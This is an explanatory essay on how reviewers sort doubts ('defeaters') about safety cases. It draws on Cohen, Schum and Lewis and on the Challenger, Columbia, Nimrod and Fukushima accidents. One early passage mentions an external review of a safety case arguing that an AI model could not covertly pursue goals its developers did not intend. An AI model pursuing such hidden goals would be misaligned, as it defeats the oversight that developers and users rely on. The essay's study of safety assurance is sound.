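# Filtering Safety-Argument Defeaters by Relevance and Credibility

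## Doubts about a safety argument and the three tests used to sort them

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and artificial intelligence (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The published safety frameworks of two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, include a role for safety cases.

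A reviewer can keep raising objections to a safety argument for as long as there is time. Specialists call a stated reason for doubt a defeater. Some defeaters expose a fatal flaw, but others are irrelevant, far-fetched or trivial, and answering all of them takes effort away from the ones that matter. Someone therefore has to sort them, and may too quickly dismiss a doubt that turns out to be true.

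### The parts of a safety case and the people who check it

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares a safety case to a case in court. Fingerprints and witnesses are evidence, but a lawyer still has to argue that they point to the defendant's guilt. A safety case likewise consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning steps that lead from the evidence to the claims.

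Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* (2013) uses a medical device with a keypad as its example. One claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence includes a design review that found no ambiguities. The reasoning step is the rule that if such a review finds no ambiguities, there are none. Writers often leave a rule like this unstated, although the claim depends on it as much as on the review.

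The organisation responsible for the system normally writes the safety case. In British nuclear regulation this is the dutyholder, the body legally responsible for safety at a site, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) restated in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The site licence requires the licensee to arrange for its safety cases to be produced and assessed, and ONR inspectors check that it does. ONR also assesses cases itself.

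AI developers also write their own safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worry that developers may therefore reason towards the answer they want. They recommend three rounds of criticism: by the writing team, by colleagues who did not write the case, and by outsiders. The writers can then argue as strongly as they like for the case, because others are arguing against it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt at the third round. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

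This division of labour matters because, unless an outsider has a say in the sorting, the people who want the case to succeed also decide which doubts need no answer.

### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues introduce the kinds of defeater with a toy argument: "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird." An objector can attack the claim that Tweety can fly, the evidence that Tweety is a bird, or the reasoning step, which is the rule that birds can fly.

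Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. If Tweety is a penguin, the evidence is correct but the claim is false. An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. If Tweety is really a bat, the argument no longer supports the claim, even though the claim is true because bats fly. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the reasoning step. If Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile, the evidence is correct but doesn't settle whether Tweety can fly. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and the argumentation researcher Henry Prakken drew attention to the undermining kind.

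The keypad case includes all three kinds of doubt. A user who misreads a key rebuts the claim. An undermining doubt is that the experts reviewed an old version of the design, which would make their finding worthless as evidence about the present one. An undercutting doubt is that they reviewed the right design carelessly, in which case the fact that they found no ambiguities gives the claim little support.

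The last two doubts show that nobody has yet established that the keypad is clear, but they don't show that it is confusing. Replying that the doubter hasn't proved the system dangerous therefore doesn't answer an undermining or undercutting doubt. Goodenough and colleagues make the same point when they treat every kind of defeater as a reason for doubt that somebody has to remove.

### Why doubts have no natural end

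Each answer to a doubt adds new argument that a reviewer can also doubt. If the manufacturer replies that its design review followed accepted practice, someone can ask whether accepted practice is good enough for this sort of device. If it produces logs that show no user errors, someone can ask whether the logs are accurate, whether there were enough trials, and whether the users and conditions were typical. Goodenough and colleagues concede that this can go on "ad infinitum" and that most people find the idea disturbing when they first meet it. In their example, they stop when no further doubt seems credible to them, and they leave the questions about typical users and conditions open.

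General rules have the same problem. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives the example of the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature. The law fails if something rigid encases part of the bar or if somebody is hammering one end flat, and nobody can list every such exception. Further doubts can also defeat a doubt. In a story that Rushby borrows from philosophy, a witness sees Tom steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library. This seems to undermine the witness's account, but the mother turns out to have dementia, and Tom has no twin.

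Time and money are limited, however. ONR wants assessment to be proportionate and to make the most of the effort available, and that already implies choosing among doubts. Rushby accepts that checking doubts only to discard them could take a lot of work, but replies that a thorough case makes this quick because it already contains the answers. That is plausible for doubts that resemble earlier ones, and it gives reviewers a fair way to dismiss what he calls "nuisance" defeaters. It helps less when the doubt is new or the case is half built, which is when people most need a way to choose.

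### Relevance, credibility and consequence

Authors sort doubts about a safety argument mainly by three tests, though they name and group the tests differently. *Relevance* is whether the doubt, if true, would weaken the claim. *Credibility* is whether there is enough reason to think it may be true. *Consequence* is how much harm could follow if it were true and everyone ignored it.

The tests are independent of one another, as the three invented doubts below illustrate. All three are raised against the same claim, that the key markings are unambiguous on the keypad of a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein.

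- **The battery may run out during treatment.** This is credible, since batteries do run out, and the consequence could be grave. It has no bearing on the key markings, so it fails on relevance.
- **The nurses in the trial agreed among themselves to hide their mistakes.** If they did, the error logs are worthless and a dangerous ambiguity may have gone unnoticed. The doubt is relevant and the stakes are high, but nothing suggests that it happened, so it fails on credibility.
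- **Users confuse the two keys that set the volume of the key click.** The logs show them doing it, and it contradicts the claim outright. The harm is a click that is slightly too loud, so the doubt fails on consequence.

The battery example shows a risk of the relevance test in particular. A doubt that is irrelevant to one claim can be vital to another, so whoever removes it from the first has to make sure it is raised against the second. Software gives little help here. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a tool that tracks how doubts spread through an argument, but the tool treats every doubt as one that, if true, defeats the part it points to. A person has to judge whether it does.

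Credibility is harder to settle, because an absence of reasons may only mean that nobody has looked. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. The form includes the doubt's source, which helps a reader tell a doubt based on observation from a hypothetical one. The paper's worked example concerns a drone that may fail to detect other aircraft. According to the card, the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions, which makes the doubt credible enough to consider. The nurses' conspiracy has no such evidence behind it, but a trial that relied on nurses to report their own errors would not have produced any.

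A doubt also has to be specific before anyone can apply the tests. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Nobody can judge how likely or harmful such a doubt is. The fair response is to ask the objector what might break and how, since they may have a more precise worry in mind.

The terms vary. Rushby wants managers to screen proposed defeaters for "relevance, effectiveness, and parsimony" but does not explain how to apply these criteria. Gohar and colleagues record severity, impact and likelihood, where severity means how badly the doubt damages the reasoning. A doubt can be severe in this sense and still do little harm in the world, as with the key-click volume, so when an assessor calls a doubt "minor", it helps to ask whether that refers to the damage to the reasoning or the harm in the world.

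### What can happen to a doubt

Another doubt about the pump is that the nurses who tried out the keypad were unusually experienced, so their clean record is weak evidence that newcomers would use it without errors. This doubt can end in five ways.

The manufacturer may *refute* the doubt by producing staff records showing that the trial group had the same mix of experience as the wards that will use the pump. If the records show otherwise, the manufacturer can make a *repair*, either by redesigning the keys or by running a new trial with newcomers. It can also *narrow the claim* so that the case covers only nurses with two years' experience. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Once the claim excludes use below freezing, the failed test is irrelevant to it, but the hardware is no better and safety now depends on users obeying the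 restriction.

The manufacturer may instead *accept* the doubt by recording that the trial group may have been unrepresentative and explaining why the remaining risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues require this justification to consider both likelihood and impact. In Assurance 2.0, the framework they work in, the doubt that remains is called a residual doubt. Lastly, the manufacturer may *dismiss* the doubt by deciding that it needs no answer.

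Doubts about a single argument may end in several of these ways. In an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), one doubt leads to new claims, new evidence answers another, and the assessor judges a third not applicable.

Refuting a doubt shows that it is false, whereas dismissing it relies on someone's opinion that it is irrelevant, incredible or harmless, and the doubt may still be true. The two are easy to confuse because both remove the doubt as an obstacle. The staff records would still be a good answer if a different manager read them next year. "We did not think it likely" is only as reliable as the person who thought so, and it may go out of date when the pump moves to a different kind of hospital. Dismissal also takes much less work than refutation, which makes it tempting for a team with a deadline.

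For this reason, Gohar and colleagues want teams to write down the reasons and assumptions behind every dismissal, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question. They admit that written records will not stop what they call defeater hacking, in which a team omits, mislabels or hand-picks doubts to make its case look robust. Their proposal draws on a survey of 46 papers and two worked examples. Studies of how people use the cards in practice are still to come.

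### Weighing a doubt against the cost of checking it

Credibility and consequence pull against each other. An unlikely doubt may deserve attention if the harm would be great, and a likely one may not if the harm is slight. A simple rule combines them: check a doubt when its probability multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the check. In symbols, check when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the doubt is true and leads to the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of checking.

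Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 1 in 1,000, the loss would be £10 million, and a check that costs £5,000 would prevent it. The expected loss is £10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = £10,000, twice the cost of the check, so the check is worth making.

If the true probability is still 1 in 1,000 but the assessor guesses 1 in 10,000, the expected loss appears to be £1,000, so under the rule the assessor ignores the doubt and saves the £5,000. That choice costs £10,000 on average. The rule's answer changes at 1 in 2,000, so even a guess just under half the true probability leads to the wrong decision.

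A new kind of system may have no record of failures that could be used to tell these probabilities apart. Barrett and colleagues face this problem with novel AI-enabled cyberattacks, because a risk assessment requires the likelihood and severity of attacks that, by definition, nobody yet understands well. The multiplication adds no information to such a guess, but it can make the guess look more reliable than it is.

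The other terms also need judgement. If the check has only an even chance of catching the fault in time, its expected benefit falls to £5,000, exactly its cost, and the rule no longer justifies it. Putting a price on injury or death is first a moral decision, and the people who would suffer the loss are often not those who would pay for the check. The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the doubts. If ten separate doubts each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and threaten the same £10 million loss, each fails the rule when assessed alone, but a single £5,000 check that settled all ten would pass comfortably.

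A team can use the same factors more modestly, to decide which doubts to examine first. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by their possible effects on confidence in the main claim and on the logic of the argument, the probability that they will prove justified, and the effort needed to resolve them. A bad estimate then delays a doubt without removing it, as long as the team eventually works through the whole list. The break-even figure also helps when assessors cannot agree on a probability, because they may still agree on whether it is above or below 1 in 2,000. If they cannot, £5,000 is a small amount to spend on finding out.

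## Philosophical accounts of which possibilities may be ignored, 1970 to 2001

Philosophers of science, law and knowledge also have to deal with endless doubts. A general law may fail in untested conditions, an honest witness may not have seen clearly, and a sceptic can always ask how people know they aren't dreaming. L. Jonathan Cohen, David Schum and David Lewis each proposed ways to decide which of these possibilities need attention. Graydon (2016) explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* that safety researchers later borrowed from Cohen and Schum. Lewis wrote about knowledge in general, but safety reviewers face a similar choice about which possibilities to ignore.

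### Cohen's method of relevant variables

Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, started from Francis Bacon's complaint in 1620 that merely listing favourable instances is a poor sort of induction. Bacon thought that support for a general rule should grow with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, and that one counterexample counts against it however many favourable instances there are. He planned to set out exact rules in a later volume but never did. Cohen worked out his own in *The Implications of Induction* (1970) and *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

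On Cohen's account, each field of enquiry has a list of relevant variables. A variable is a kind of circumstance that can differ between observations, such as temperature or smell, and it is relevant if it has falsified at least one generalization in the field. Researchers rank the variables by their power to falsify, highest first. They then run a series of tests, adding variables in that order while still varying the earlier ones.

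Cohen's example is the work of Karl von Frisch, the Austrian scientist who first showed that honeybees see colour, as Scientific American's *Inside the Wonderful World of Bee Cognition* recounts. Von Frisch placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They did, but a colour-blind bee might have done the same by learning the card's brightness, since it would see blue as a shade of grey, or by following a smell or recognising a shape. Von Frisch therefore set the blue card among a series of grey ones, and the bees still picked it out. He also varied the smell and shape of the food source to see whether either explained their success better than colour did.

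The table below arranges these checks as Cohen's method requires. The order of the variables is only an illustration.

| Test | What the experimenter varies | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: normal conditions | The bees do not reliably return to blue |
| 2 | Brightness | They were going by the shade of the card |
| 3 | Brightness and smell | They were following a scent |
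| 4 | Brightness, smell and shape | They were recognising a shape |

Each test should include the earlier ones, because separate tests can mislead. Suppose colour-blind bees find food by brightness when they can and by smell when they can't. They will seem to see blue in a test that varies only the brightness, because they can use smell, and in one that varies only the smell, because they can use brightness. Only a test that varies both will show that they can't see blue.

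Cohen wrote the result as *i*|*n*, where *i* is the last test that the generalization passed and *n* is the number of tests. A claim about bees that passed the first three tests in the table and failed the fourth would have the grade 3|4. A rival claim that failed the third test would have the grade 2|4, and the evidence would support it less well.

Repeating a test can't raise the grade. A thousand more flights to the same blue card provide no evidence about what happens when the smell changes, though they might show that an earlier pass was a mistake and so lower the grade. Cohen applied the same reasoning to statistics. An investigator with enough time and money can usually get a larger sample, which justifies more confidence in an estimate. But more time and money can't guarantee a higher grade, because that requires the estimate to hold up when conditions change.

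### Why the grade is only a rank

A grade of 3|4 is a rank and doesn't mean 75%. The step from the first test to the second may be much harder than the step from the third to the fourth, and relevance has no unit for measuring the difference.

Grades from different fields are harder still to compare. Cohen observed that whether a bird is mating is perhaps more relevant to its plumage than temperature is, and that pregnancy may be less relevant to a drug's toxicity than medical history. Each field has its own variables, which differ in number and in power. A claim about a drug with the grade 5|10 might therefore have stronger or weaker support than a claim about bees with the grade 3|4, and we can't tell which from the grades. Only the two ends of the scale, no resistance to falsification and full resistance, mean the same in every field. Graydon later used this point against engineers who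 count eliminated doubts as if all were equally important.

The grades also follow different rules from ordinary probabilities, as Levi (2008) explains in the memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but on Cohen's scale both can be zero, which means that nobody has evidence either way. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that probable must accept of each ticket that it will lose, although one of them will win. Cohen grades both "this ticket will win" and "this ticket will lose" at zero and suspends judgement.

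The same is true of a doubt that nobody has investigated. For example, the claim that a pump's keys confuse its users and the claim that they don't both have a grade of zero.

Under Cohen's rule, a set of claims taken together has the grade of its weakest member, so an argument with fifty steps can get the same grade as an argument with two. With ordinary probabilities, ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Cohen's rule therefore seems too generous to long arguments. Schum's work on witnesses offers a way to keep track of what a long argument takes on trust.

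### Schum's questions about a witness

Schum, a scholar of evidence, divided the inference from a witness's report to the reported event into three steps in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994, reissued 2001). Suppose a witness says that a car went through a red light. The first step is to infer that the witness believes the report, which is a matter of *veracity*. The second is to infer that the belief came from what the witness saw and not from, say, a dislike of the driver, which is a matter of *objectivity*. The third is to infer that what the witness saw was accurate, which is a matter of *observational sensitivity* and depends on eyesight, weather and distance.

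Each step relies on a generalization, such as "people report events they believe", that is true of most people but may not be true of this witness. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), which applies Schum's scheme to ancient history, stresses that a generalization lends the inference little support if nobody has checked it against the particular witness. Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, separates credibility from competence, which he defines as having been in a position to observe the event and having understood it, so a competent witness can still lie.

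Cohen's ordered tests don't transfer easily to a courtroom. Von Frisch could change the smell of the food and repeat his experiment, but a lawyer can't repeat an accident to vary how truthful the witness is. Because the event happened only once, there are also no statistics on how truthful this witness is about it. Lawyers have lists of useful questions, and Schum gives six about veracity, but he expects people to disagree about which matter most and even about whether the witness has passed them. He therefore drops Cohen's requirement that each test include the earlier ones, but keeps the central idea that a generalization gains support by surviving serious attempts to show that it fails in the case at hand.

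Schum also counts the questions left open. Suppose a witness has satisfied the court on 4 of 6 questions about veracity, 3 of 4 about objectivity and 2 of 5 about observation. The number of open questions grows from 2 to 3 to 6 along the chain:

(6 − 4) + (4 − 3) + (5 − 2) = 6.

Anyone who accepts the testimony assumes that all six would have turned out well. Longer arguments tend to involve more such assumptions, even when their weakest steps are no worse than those of shorter arguments.

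This addition is hard to reconcile with Schum's insistence that the grades are ranks, which cannot be meaningfully added. Graydon suggests reading the total as an illustration of how much the court is taking on trust. To compare two witnesses, the court would ask both the same questions in the same order and compare their ranks at each step. A witness with the ranks 4, 3 and 2 is at least as credible as one with 3, 3 and 1. The court could not say whether the first witness is more credible than one with 5, 3 and 1, because the other witness does better on veracity and worse on observation. Two judges who asked the questions in different orders could also disagree about who is more credible.

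A reviewer could apply Schum's questions to the nurses who reported their own errors in the drug pump trial. The nurses may have hidden their mistakes, liked the new pump so much that they didn't count some slips as errors, or pressed a wrong key without noticing. A manager who dismisses "the nurses' reports may be wrong" because the nurses are honest and a conspiracy is far-fetched has dealt only with veracity. The other two doubts are more ordinary and remain unanswered.

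### Lewis's rules for ignoring possibilities

Cohen and Schum grade how well a claim has stood up to testing. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, asks when a person can be said to know something when some possibilities of error remain. People clearly know a great deal. Yet it sounds contradictory to say that a woman knows her door is locked but hasn't ruled out that it is open, and her evidence can never rule out some possibilities, such as a perfect hallucination.

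Lewis's solution relies on context limiting what "every" covers. Someone who says that every glass is empty, and that it's time for another round, isn't talking about all the glasses in the world. Similarly, a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those "that we are properly ignoring". Evidence eliminates a possibility if the person's experience or memory would be different if that possibility were real. The definition therefore depends on what people may properly ignore, and Lewis gives a set of rules for deciding this.

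Some of the rules forbid ignoring certain possibilities. One of these is the *rule of actuality*, under which nobody may properly ignore what is in fact the case. If the door is open, it is wrong to ignore that possibility, however sensible ignoring it seems. People can break this rule without being able to tell that they have.

Under Lewis's *rule of belief*, people may not ignore a possibility to which they give, or ought to give, a high enough degree of belief. How high depends on the stakes, and even a low degree may be enough when a mistake would be disastrous. Jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy is the world's greatest dog trainer. Like comparing expected loss with the cost of a check, the rule combines credibility and consequence, but Lewis sets no threshold. Because the rule also covers the belief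 people ought to have, a manager can't escape it by refusing to believe good evidence.

The *rule of resemblance* says that if one possibility may not be ignored, neither may others that are strikingly like it. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that reads 4:39, and by luck it is 4:39. Their belief about the time is true and reasonable, but Lewis denies that it is knowledge, because they could just as well have looked at the same clock at 4:22. He treats the lottery similarly. Each ticket's possible win is like the others, and one of them will happen, so nobody may ignore any of them.

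This rule has to be limited, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. A world in which a demon deceives everyone resembles the real one in all the evidence people have. Lewis says that this resemblance doesn't count, but admits that he can't reformulate the rule to exclude it without an ad hoc exception. A safety team would have the same trouble deciding which earlier accidents involved systems enough like its own to matter.

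Other rules permit people to ignore certain possibilities. The *rule of reliability* lets them assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly in the case at hand. The *rules of method* let them assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of the evidence is the true one. The *rule of conservatism* lets them ignore what those around them normally ignore, provided everyone knows that everyone ignores it. All these permissions are provisional. For example, a pump manufacturer could start by assuming that the nurses in its trial were typical, but if they were in fact unusually experienced, the rule of actuality overrides the permission.

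### The rule of attention

Lewis's remaining prohibition is the *rule of attention*, which he calls "more a triviality than a rule". People who are attending to a possibility aren't ignoring it, so they aren't properly ignoring it. If their evidence doesn't eliminate the possibility either, they don't know any claim it would make false.

In Lewis's theory, mentioning a doubt can take away a person's knowledge without any new evidence, though only while the person attends to the doubt. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, call this the theory's bad news, because knowledge "evaporates" once people take up sceptical possibilities. Lewis accepts this and adds that a person who is good at thinking up far-fetched possibilities knows less than a duller person with the same evidence.

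Sometimes people can agree to stop attending to a possibility. In one of Lewis's examples, somebody suggests suspecting the butler because he has a criminal record, then finds out that the record belonged to the previous butler. Everyone is glad to drop the idea, and before long they really do ignore it. This is harder when people want different things. If a defence lawyer raises a far-fetched possibility, the jurors may wish to ignore it but at first can only pretend to. Lewis thinks that while they are pretending, there may be no definite answer to whether they know that the accused is guilty.

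Lewis anticipates an objection from people who accept that knowledge can be fallible. They see no reason why a silly possibility should start to matter because somebody has mentioned it. They would change the definition of knowledge to except the possibilities that people *could* properly have ignored, so that paying attention to a far-fetched possibility could never make it relevant.

Lewis replies that he wanted to explain why the sceptic's argument seems irresistible even though its conclusion is absurd. The rule of attention explains this because the sceptic changes which possibilities count by talking about them. People who never find the argument compelling do not need the explanation, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

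The reply is reasonable as an account of how people use the word "know", but it gives no reason to think that voicing a doubt makes it more likely to be correct or more worth checking. Lewis seems to see this, because he says that jurors' most important questions are how strongly to believe in the accused's guilt and how to vote, regardless of what they can truly be said to know. A safety regulator is in much the same position. If regulators used the rule of attention to decide which doubts needed an answer, one persistent objector could hold up any system forever, and a manufacturer could protect its case by making sure nobody objected.

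Lewis's distinction between better and worse knowledge is more useful here. He looks around his study and doesn't see Possum, his cat. In many conversations he could truly say that he knows Possum isn't there, although he hasn't opened the desk drawers. If he opens them, he knows it *better*, because he relies more on eliminating possibilities and less on ignoring them. He also still knows it when somebody asks about the drawers. For the same reason, a safety case that refutes a doubt is better than one that dismisses it.

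### A new system with little record

Cohen judges relevance by a field's record of failures, whereas Lewis judges it largely by what the people concerned believe or ought to believe, what is at stake and what they are attending to. The contrast isn't absolute, because Lewis's rule of actuality depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows, and Levi notes that for Cohen the inquirer's background information and problem determine which variables are relevant and in what order. Still, the two approaches offer different help when a field has hardly any record of failures.

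If the manufacturer replaced the pump's keypad with a microphone, so that nurses spoke the dose, the long record of confusing key markings would be of little use. Engineers could borrow variables from speech recognition in other settings, where background noise and accents might have caused errors. But Cohen asked what could justify assuming that factors interact in one field exactly as they do in another, and the engineers would have to guess the variables' order of importance on a hospital ward. Worse, a kind of failure that has never happened would not be on Cohen's list, because it has falsified nothing. A team that treated the list as complete would therefore dismiss doubts specific to the new pump as irrelevant.

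Lewis's rules can be applied from the start. If the pump registers "fifty" when the nurse says "fifteen", the patient could die, so under the rule of belief even a small degree of belief in such an error means it may not be ignored. If nurses sometimes mishear doses that colleagues read out, the rule of resemblance also counts against ignoring the error. But Lewis doesn't say how small the degree of belief can be, and the rule of actuality can't be applied until somebody knows what the pump actually does.

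Lewis's rules permitting people to ignore possibilities are also weakest here. The rule of reliability covers fairly reliable processes, and nobody has yet shown that the microphone is one. The rule of conservatism would let the team ignore whatever its whole industry ignores, but a young industry may ignore a danger only because that danger hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The team could follow Lewis in using stakes and resemblance to choose which doubts to examine, then examine them with Cohen's cumulative tests. That would mean testing the microphone with noise and unfamiliar accents together, because a pump that recognizes spoken doses correctly with either one alone may still get a dose wrong with both.

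## Accidents in which a known doubt had been set aside, 1986 to 2011

People who ignore a real danger break Lewis's rule of actuality, and they may learn of their mistake only from an accident. Before each of the four accidents described here, somebody raised a doubt about safety and somebody else set it aside. Only the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a document called a safety case. At NASA and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, other reviews served the same purpose of justifying continued operation.

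### The cold O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket had failed. Rubber rings called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from leaking through the joint.

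NASA had known for years that the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters could fail. From December 1982 it classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a ring on an earlier flight came back eroded, the agency placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The problem did not appear in the readiness papers for Challenger, which were several inches thick.

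On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and would seal the joint too slowly. He had inspected the boosters from the 53°F flight and found jet-black grease behind an O-ring, a sign that hot gas had got past it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA that the company advised against launching below 53°F.

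The NASA staff on the conference call questioned the doubt's credibility. They asked Boisjoly to quantify it, and he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight was much worse. Mulloy addressed the consequences, arguing that the joint would still have one effective seal even if the first ring was slow.

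Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for half an hour. They discussed tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of it. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting and, by Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had already decided not to report the concern to the level above him, and the Commission found that the people who gave final approval never heard of it.

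The argument from the 75°F flight was weak because it compared only two launches. The Commission later counted all 24 launches before the accident. The rings showed heat damage on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on all three of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 2,024, or about 1.7%. This would have been a good reason to take Boisjoly's doubt seriously, although it doesn't give the risk at 26°F, where nobody had any experience.

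### The foam strike on Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, according to the accident board's report, which Spaceflight Now reproduces.

NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam in this way. But it had done so on most flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how managers came to see the damage as a "turnaround" problem, meaning a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers continued shuttle flights, under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. They justified this by saying that foam had never caused dangerous damage and that nothing had changed.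 Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, called this reasoning "lousy" in an email while the shuttle was in orbit.

The doubt about Columbia came from people who studied film of the launch. Bob Page, who led that group, asked for military images of the wing in orbit. A NASA case study (2011) recounts that engineers at the contractor United Space Alliance classed the foam strike as "out-of-family", meaning that it was outside previous experience and so more worrying than earlier strikes. The accident investigation board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now.

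Ham cancelled the requests after finding no formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers therefore had to estimate the damage with a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The model predicted that the foam could go through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. The managers heard that the flight was in no danger, but they heard little about how uncertain the estimate was.

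Everyone agreed that foam had hit the wing, so this was mainly a dismissal on consequence. Ham also said that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage in orbit. That would be a reason not to act on a finding of damage, but it wasn't evidence that the wing was sound. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though very difficult. It also found, according to Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the flight was enough to work out what the foam had done. When investigators fired foam at a real wing panel that summer, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

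### Hazard H73 in the Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had collected in a compartment, where a duct carrying very hot air set it alight. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

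BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had raised this doubt itself when it carried out the first two phases of the safety case, listing the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. But it left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these hazards it recommended only "further work". Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately didn't disclose the scale of these gaps when it handed the work over in 2004.

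The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team then had to decide what to do about the open hazards. It classified H73 as "Tolerable" because it judged an explosion in the compartment to be "improbable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that the risk should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action. A BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004.

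The grade also depended on fuel leaks being improbable, which the safety case defined as perhaps one aircraft having a leak in the life of the fleet. The RAF's Board of Inquiry found about 40 leaks a year in the maintenance records. FlightGlobal reported that the Board listed the "overly optimistic" rating among the factors that contributed to the loss. Anyone with access to the fault records could have checked the estimate, which makes it a worse mistake than misjudging something that had never happened.

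Another chance to correct the rating came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case wasn't finished until March 2005, after nearly four years and at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

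### The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station stood on Japan's Pacific coast, with the buildings of four of its six reactors about 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 its operator, TEPCO, calculated that the highest tsunami to expect was 5.7 metres. The same year a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where historical records showed none. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for a particular stretch.

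In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had a subsidiary work out what such an earthquake would do to the plant. The subsidiary moved a model of an 1896 earthquake from further north to the sea off Fukushima and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. In June the engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep using the older method until the study was finished. The Japanese government's investigation committee reported in December 2011 that Muto and a senior colleague saw the figure as hypothetical and didn't believe such a wave would come.

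TEPCO gave the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. The engineering society still hadn't finished its study four days later, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of about 14 to 15 metres over the site. The wave flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

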